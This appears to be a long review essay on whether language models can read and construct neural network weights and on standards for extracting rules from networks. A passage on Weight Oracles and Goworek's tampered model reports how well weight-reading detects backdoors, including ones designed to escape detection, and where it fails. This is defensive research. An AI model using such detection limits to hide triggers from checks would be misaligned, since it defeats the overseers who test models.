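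Astra had tried to write a program here too. Its first layer detected strokes, loops and bars, and its second compared them with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The program classified half the digits correctly, five times as many as expected by chance, so verbal knowledge of what digits look like can partly be turned into weights. But the trained network must respond to many details that these rules leave out, and a short program for it may not exist.

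Feedback from images raises the score a lot. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, let Claude Fable 5.2 revise a different network 50 times. After each attempt, Claude saw how often the network mistook each digit for each of the others in 10,000 training images. Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on new images. Claude used around half of the steps to take measurements and then rebuilt the classifier from them, so much of the improvement came from the data. Astra scored 50% in the earlier test with only one reply and no images, so that score is not an upper limit on what a language model can write.

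### Constructed weights and learned weights

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, compared constructed and trained networks more directly. They gave Astra 1,461 problems about building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, but it couldn't train a network or run one more than 50 times. It solved 1,218 problems, including all 478 in which a program had constructed the weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, and the other two came from a task in which it had no weights to read.

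Constructed networks were not always easy to read. In one task, a recurrent network of about 20 units contained six counters, and the researchers had shuffled and rescaled the units. Astra had to work out after how many steps each output starts to repeat. With two counters that repeat every 4 and every 6 steps, the answer could be 12. With six counters, it can exceed 10 trillion, but a single run covers only 1,024 steps. In an approach related to the older technique of automaton extraction, Astra read the counters and their periods from the weights and combined them using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. It got all 20 answers right without running the network.

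Astra also solved most of the problems with learned weights. It failed 31% of those whose answer depended on data it couldn't see, usually photographs, but only 6% of the rest. This suggests that training is only part of the difficulty. A photo classifier's weights determine its answer to every image, but they don't fully show what photographs are like.

In one task that Astra always failed, it had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It averaged the weights for the two breeds, or nearly so. Suppose breed P has the weights (5, 0), breed Q has (0, 5) and some other class has (3, 1). A photograph of P might produce the features (2, 0):

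| Weights | Score for the photograph |
|---|---|
| P alone: (5, 0) | 10 |
| Average of P and Q: (2.5, 2.5) | 5 |
| Larger of each pair: (5, 5) | 10 |
| Other class: (3, 1) | 6 |

A photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging each pair of weights halves the score, and the other class scores higher. Taking the larger weight in each pair avoids this because the features are never negative. This rule worked for eight of the ten networks. Astra found it on its own after the researchers told it that the features are never negative.

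These limits are changing quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave seven newer or rival models 30 of the problems on which Astra had done worst. Astra had solved one of the 15 that depended on unseen photographs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 14. Some of that gain is to be expected because the researchers had picked the older model's worst results, but this probably doesn't explain most of it. Results on repairs were less favourable in *WeightBench* (2026), a separate set of tests. Models could write working control networks from scratch, but they couldn't fix a fault without damaging other behaviour. Solving any of these problems is also easier than decompiling a trained network, since a model can merge two classes correctly without being able to write out the rule for either.

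### Reading the input layer

The best-known example of reading trained weights is identifying which game a network plays. In the Turing Institute's runs, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both did no better than chance, so the information they used must have been in the weights.

Much of the rule was in the first layer. Goedecke (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that each weight there belongs to a known square of the board and a kind of object named in the prompt, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of Python turn these weights into a heatmap. In the Breakout heatmap, the agent's weights form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and the Pac-Man heatmap shows the maze. These patterns arise because training barely changes the weights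 of an input that is never active, so the first layer roughly records where each kind of object appeared.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games to see whether Astra could read anything beyond this layout. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by walking to it and choosing to do nothing. Astra found all nine holes and identified the game in every run, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but in every run it missed the shooting and identified the game as Frogger.

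The one exception came in a third game, where the player stays on the middle row and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run out of three, Astra noticed that these actions had strong, specialised weights although the player never moved up or down, and concluded that they must fire at targets above and below. Here Astra inferred what the network's actions do as well as where things are.

Kundu removed the picture by training networks on an Atari console's memory, which is a list of 128 numbers with no spatial layout. Claude still named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly identified which memory locations a network relied on, but for Breakout and Pong it then recognised those locations from published lists. For Ms. Pac-Man it found the important locations but recalled no matching list, and it never named the game correctly.

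### What a reader brings to the weights

Claude often filled gaps in this way with whatever was most familiar. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to four control networks so that they all had the same number of each, and accidentally matched the numbers in a well-known task called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with different numbers, it was right in all seven attempts where it noticed the unused inputs or mentioned that there might be some, and wrong in the other 21.

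Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, distinguished between what comes from the weights and what comes from memory. The networks had about 125,000 parameters and classified small images. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a famous dataset whose ten classes have a standard order, in which outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changed only the numbering, so the network was as accurate as before.

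Claude Opus 5.5 read all the weights as text, without tools. It correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 formed a group. Then it concluded that the groups matched the standard order, and it got all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted wrong:

| Output | Real class after reordering | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
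| 7 | Truck | Horse |

The weights don't include class names such as "truck", so any reader has to supply them. But a reader who had followed the features from the image to the outputs could have worked out which group was the vehicles. Claude seems to have found a real pattern in the last layer and attached remembered names to it. It did the same with a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It found a feature for dark green and the output that this feature favoured, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

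These results show that a correct name is weak evidence of having read a network's rule, at least when the data are famous. They don't show that Claude could never read one, because Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader.

The strongest evidence that a language model can read part of an algorithm from trained weights comes from experiments where it could use Python. Some attention heads in language models look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Kundu trained three small models, one each on computer code, romanised Japanese and English, removed the parts that connect them to characters, and asked Claude to find these heads without running the models. Claude's answer included the right head in all 15 runs. It multiplied weight matrices to see what each head looks for and what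 it passes on, a method that human researchers had published in 2021. When asked which language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was wrong for the models trained on code and Japanese.

### Weight Oracles

One can train a language model specifically to read weights instead of using a general-purpose model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Its first task was to predict a tiny transformer's output from that transformer's weights and an input. They used a different transformer at every training step, so Qwen couldn't memorise the answers.

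Qwen first had to learn the weighted sum that every unit computes. Its accuracy was no better than chance for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92% around step 2,200, another case of grokking. But when it had to work through a whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%. It had learned to ignore the weights and look only at the block's input, which is enough to get 45.1% because the block adds its result to that input.

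The researchers solved the problem by having Qwen read one weight matrix at a time, five for each prediction, while ordinary code did everything in between. With this help, Qwen predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy. So a language model can learn to read weights reliably, but here people had to write the code that joined the steps together. The method also simulates the transformer rather than decompiling it into a program, so it gives the output for each input but no shorter statement of the rule.

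In the second part of the study, Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen to answer questions about faults in a network's weights, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" They then tested it on networks with backdoors, which it had never seen in training. A backdoor makes a network misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the input. Qwen rated a network with a simple backdoor as more suspicious than a clean one 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, some designed to escape detection, it did so 81% of the time. At a setting that caught 94% of the simple backdoors, it also flagged a fifth of the clean networks. All these networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and the researchers say that Qwen detects statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism itself.

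Goworek and colleagues found a similar limit in larger networks. They tampered with a language model during training. Reading only the weights, Astra picked out that model in all 10 runs, but it never found the trigger or described what they had taught the model to do.

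## What would count as having extracted a rule?

Researchers who say they have found a network's rule may mean that they have matched its outputs, that they have predicted what happens when an activation changes, or that they have a program that runs in the network's place. The table lists six standards, roughly from weakest to strongest. Each has a loophole, and each makes sense only if the ones above it are also met. For example, a short rule is no use if it is wrong.

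| Standard for the rule | What it rules out | How to pass without having the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the outputs on tested cases | Rules that get a tested case wrong | List the tested cases |
| Matches on unfamiliar cases, mistakes included | Such lists, and the rule of the task wherever the network breaks it | Train a second network to imitate the first |
| Predicts the effects of interventions | Right answers by the wrong steps | Copy the weights, or search for a contrived mapping |
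| Is much shorter than the weights | Copies and complete records | Compress the file |
| Leaves no unexplained remainder | Accounts of the easy part only | Add a clause for every exception |
| Can replace the part it describes | Accounts too vague to run | Install something that does the job better |

### Matching the outputs

A rule can fit every tested case by luck. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Both may be true, but only the law gives a reason to expect the next case to fit.

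New cases are a better test, especially ones the network gets wrong. Suppose a network that has to find the second-largest number in a sequence stores the largest number so far and moves it to second place whenever a bigger one arrives. It gets 3, 7, 9 right but fails on 9, 3, 7, because no bigger number follows the 9 and so nothing moves into second place. A researcher who noticed that the network failed only when the largest number came before the second-largest could guess the method without looking inside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend looking for such "signatures" of particular algorithms in edge cases and patterns of breakdown. They think interpretability researchers have neglected such evidence by treating behaviour and mechanism as separate subjects.

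But a second network trained to imitate the first might reproduce its mistakes too, and nobody would understand either network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without reasons to an oracle's prophecies, which people can trust only because of the oracle's track record.

### A complete record of the computation

Interventions expose rules that reach the right answers by the wrong steps, as they did when "either difference" failed for network A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation is probably close to the truth if it predicts the activations at every layer and their responses to interventions, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. This argument is good when the researcher has fixed the mapping between network and explanation in advance, but much weaker when the researcher can search for a mapping. Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect scores by searching, even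 on networks with random weights.

One can also predict every intervention without any insight at all. Here is everything that network A does with the input (1,1):

relu(1·1 + 1·1 + 0) = 2

relu(1·1 + 1·1 − 1) = 1

1·2 − 2·1 = 0

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a record like this the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, and they point out that it is a formal proof of the network's output for that input. It is still a poor explanation, because these three lines don't show what A does with (0,1), and for a large language model the record of a single word would run to billions of lines.

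A copy of the weights meets every standard in the table except length. It covers all inputs, matches every mistake, predicts the effect of every intervention, leaves nothing out and can replace the original. The length standard is therefore needed for more than the reader's convenience, because without it a network would count as its own explanation.

### How short is short enough?

Seiller asks that an algorithm be succinct, meaning that its size grows more slowly than the size of the program it describes. He leaves the exact rate open. If the limit were the square root of the program's size, the algorithm for a program of a million symbols could be at most a thousand symbols long. He grants that the full list of a network's matrices describes a computation, but argues that it shouldn't count as informative.

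A test based only on the length of a description is easy to game. A compressed file may be much shorter than the original, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that it gives anyone a better understanding of the contents. A researcher can also shorten a description by treating complex operations as basic ones. If "find the second-largest number" counts as a basic operation, a one-step algorithm describes every program for that task.

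A training recipe can be a short, complete description of a network without explaining how the network works. For modular addition, a few lines of code can generate all the examples. Those lines, the training code and the starting value for the random numbers would fit on a few pages, and anyone who ran them on suitable hardware would get exactly the same weights. But the recipe doesn't mention the angles the network uses to add, so a reader would still have to examine the trained network to discover them. A useful measure of extraction therefore has to include the work of getting from the description to a fact about the network.

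### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on a simple task and wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain figure. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the best possible figure. The shortest shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Proofs between these extremes use the network's structure to get a better guarantee for the same length. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the research, discussed it in 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

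Suppose a network takes 20 bits and should report whether at least two of them are 1. Proving it correct by testing every input takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, runs. If each hidden unit gives all 20 inputs the same weight, the output depends only on the number of 1s, so 21 runs are enough, one for each possible count. The rule that the network counts the 1s explains its behavior and makes the proof about 50,000 times shorter.

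A plausible but mistaken explanation doesn't produce such a saving. Wu and colleagues, for example, never obtained a guarantee above 0% from the coset account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising approach because the method takes account of many of the qualities of a good explanation.

Trained weights are rarely exactly equal. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, all of them 1, and each weight is off by up to 0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 10, in case every weight is off in the same direction. If the errors are random, the total is more likely to be around 0.2. A proof must also cover every way the parts might interact, including ways that don't matter to the behaviour, so ARC thinks such guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long term.

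ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These are best guesses made by treating the parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. People reason like this when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 without a proof. For the transformer in the proofs paper, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guaranteed figures did. However, someone may later find a connection that changes the estimate.

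### Counting surprise

ARC compares heuristic explanations by how much surprise they leave, measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

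| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half has an OR opposite it | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, 256 TRUE outputs in a row are as surprising as 256 correct calls of a fair coin. Noticing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of this surprise, because an OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and removes barely more surprise than that. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One half is therefore always TRUE, which fully explains why the last gate always gives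 TRUE.

This way of counting removes the advantage of adding clauses for exceptions. Take a rule for sums modulo 113 that is right for nearly all of the 12,769 cases. Specifying one exception takes about 20 bits, roughly 14 for the sum and 7 for the answer. Recording it as an error takes about as many, so adding a clause for it gains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a similar virtue, being "hard to vary". They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small change would improve the score.

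ARC accepts a look-up table as a good enough explanation of a network that memorises, if no other explanation has a lower total. So if a rule has to be shorter than a list of cases, an explanation can be complete without containing a rule.

### Replacing part of the network

Nanda and colleagues met the last standard for part of a network. They replaced most of its hidden units with formulas, and the network worked almost as well. Such a test is convincing only if the replacement shares the original's faults. The textbook controllers that Claude substituted for trained units worked better than the originals, so they are not evidence of what the original units did. By contrast, the programs decompiled from networks that played badly played just as badly.

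### AlgZoo

These standards are hard to meet even for networks whose weights would fit on a page. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The ones that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which update their hidden units after each number:

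new hidden units = relu(weights × old hidden units + weights × latest number)

After the last number, another set of weights turns the hidden units into a score for each position. ARC wants to explain why such a network is usually right on random numbers. It defines an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy, derived from the weights without running the network on examples. An explanation counts as full understanding only if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. In practice, ARC uses an easier test and checks whether the estimate is as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing.

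The smallest network in this family that ARC describes has two hidden units and ten parameters. It takes only two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller. ARC's analysis led to a perfect handmade version, whose hidden units end with the values relu(x1 − x0) and relu(x0 − x1). Network B computes the same differences for exclusive-or. The trained version makes an error about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the trained network's possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that makes the answer right. In the other two, the answer is right only if the coefficients are almost equal, and they agree to within one part in 2,048. This small mismatch accounts for the error rate.

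The explanation takes about 40 bits, of which 14 are for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four safe regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, so it is fairly comfortable calling the explanation a full understanding. The researchers mostly checked the regions one by one, which required no elegant idea. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so that approach soon fails.

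The next network has four hidden units and 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to avoid checking everything. Their method of estimating its accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

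The network that defeated them has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Because it was too deep to take region by region, they looked for hidden units with recognisable jobs. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14, and they follow these rules approximately:

new unit 2 = relu(unit 2 + unit 4)

new unit 4 = relu(latest number − unit 2 − unit 4)

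If both start at 0 and the sequence begins 3, 9, 7, they behave as follows:

| Latest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number is negative. Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 compares the latest number with the largest so far, and units 1 and 6 make the same comparison with one earlier number left out.

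A sensible way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn and see when the maximum drops. In 3, 9, 7, the maximum stays at 9 without the 3 or the 7, but drops to 7 without the 9, so 7 is the second-largest. The researchers built a network by hand that does this for ten numbers, and it is right 99% of the time.

The handmade network solves the task well but is a poor description of the trained one. It has 22 hidden units rather than 16, and its accuracy is 3.7 percentage points higher, so the two networks must disagree on at least 3.7% of sequences. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have many strong connections, and nobody at ARC had matched them to anything in the handmade version. The researchers also hadn't dealt with the errors in their approximations, which matter more in the more complicated units. They could not use what they knew to estimate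 the trained network's accuracy well. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could use such knowledge to estimate the accuracy as well as random sampling does.

ARC's standard is demanding, but a researcher could meet it without finding a rule. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* showed how to estimate the average output of certain wide networks more accurately than by sampling, without running them. Those networks had random weights, so they had not learned any rule. Estimating a network's accuracy also doesn't reveal which sequences it fails on, and two networks that are both right 95.3% of the time can fail on different ones. ARC acknowledges that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

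### Checking a rule on every input

A researcher with a candidate rule may want to know whether it holds for every possible input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies this question for rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". The conditions can be ranges ("x1 is between 1 and 2"), inequalities ("x1 + 2·x2 is at most 3") or counts ("at least two of these five statements are true").

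For network A, one such rule is "if both inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1". It covers infinitely many inputs, but we can prove it by checking only two cases, because A's second hidden unit is either off or on. If the unit is off, x1 + x2 is at most 1, and the output equals that sum. If it is on, x1 + x2 is more than 1, so the output, 2 − (x1 + x2), is less than 1.

The units in a network of 100 ReLUs can have up to 2^100 combinations of on and off, or about 10^30. Wurm proves that checking rules is co-NP-complete for all three kinds of condition. This means a counterexample is easy to verify once found, but a fast way of confirming every true rule would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. For the proof, Wurm takes any logical formula of a certain type and constructs a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if some choice of true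 and false satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution. It can be just as hard to tell whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input.

This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out proofs for particular networks. Hara and Watanabe, for example, gave proofs for very small ones. It also applies only to rules without exceptions. If an error rate of one in a thousand is acceptable, testing 3,000 random inputs without a failure gives 95% confidence that the rate is lower. But that confidence extends only to inputs of the same kind, and a random test would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

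### What if there is no short rule?

Some networks may have no short description. Seiller proves by a counting argument that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get larger. For example, there are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^101 descriptions of 100 bits or less. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, fewer than one in 2^899 of these programs has such a description. Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect a succinct algorithm for a generic setting of a network's weights.

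But training doesn't choose weights generically. The modular addition networks have the short training recipe described above, so they are among the rare exceptions that the counting argument allows. They may still lack a short algorithm, because the training recipe isn't one. The proof therefore leaves the question open for trained networks. Seiller suggests that if trained networks do have succinct algorithms, it should be possible to describe those algorithms from the training data.

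Even a short algorithm might be no use to us if we couldn't understand its concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility of "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no explanation could make comprehensible to people. They don't claim that any exist, but if there were many and they mattered to what networks do, interpretability research might be fundamentally limited.

### Rules with a stated error

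Partial rules can still be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only at a given level of precision. They add that researchers must choose both the level of precision and how to measure it, and that both choices depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a network can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports prediction and intervention.

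We know at least two rules about the 432-parameter network. "It outputs the second-largest number" is a rule about the function, with an error rate of 4.7% on random numbers. "Units 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far" is an approximate rule about part of the algorithm. We could test it by adding 5 to unit 2 partway through a sequence. Both units should then behave as if the largest number so far had been 5 higher. Neither rule requires understanding the other 11 units.

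An error rate is more informative when it is reported with where the errors fall. GPT-4 counted letters far more accurately when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and averaging the two would hide a useful clue about how it counts. If an extracted rule's errors follow a pattern like this, part of the rule is still missing. Otherwise, the exceptions have to be listed case by case, and a complete account of the network would consist of a rule and a list, as Pinker and Prince thought was true of English verbs.
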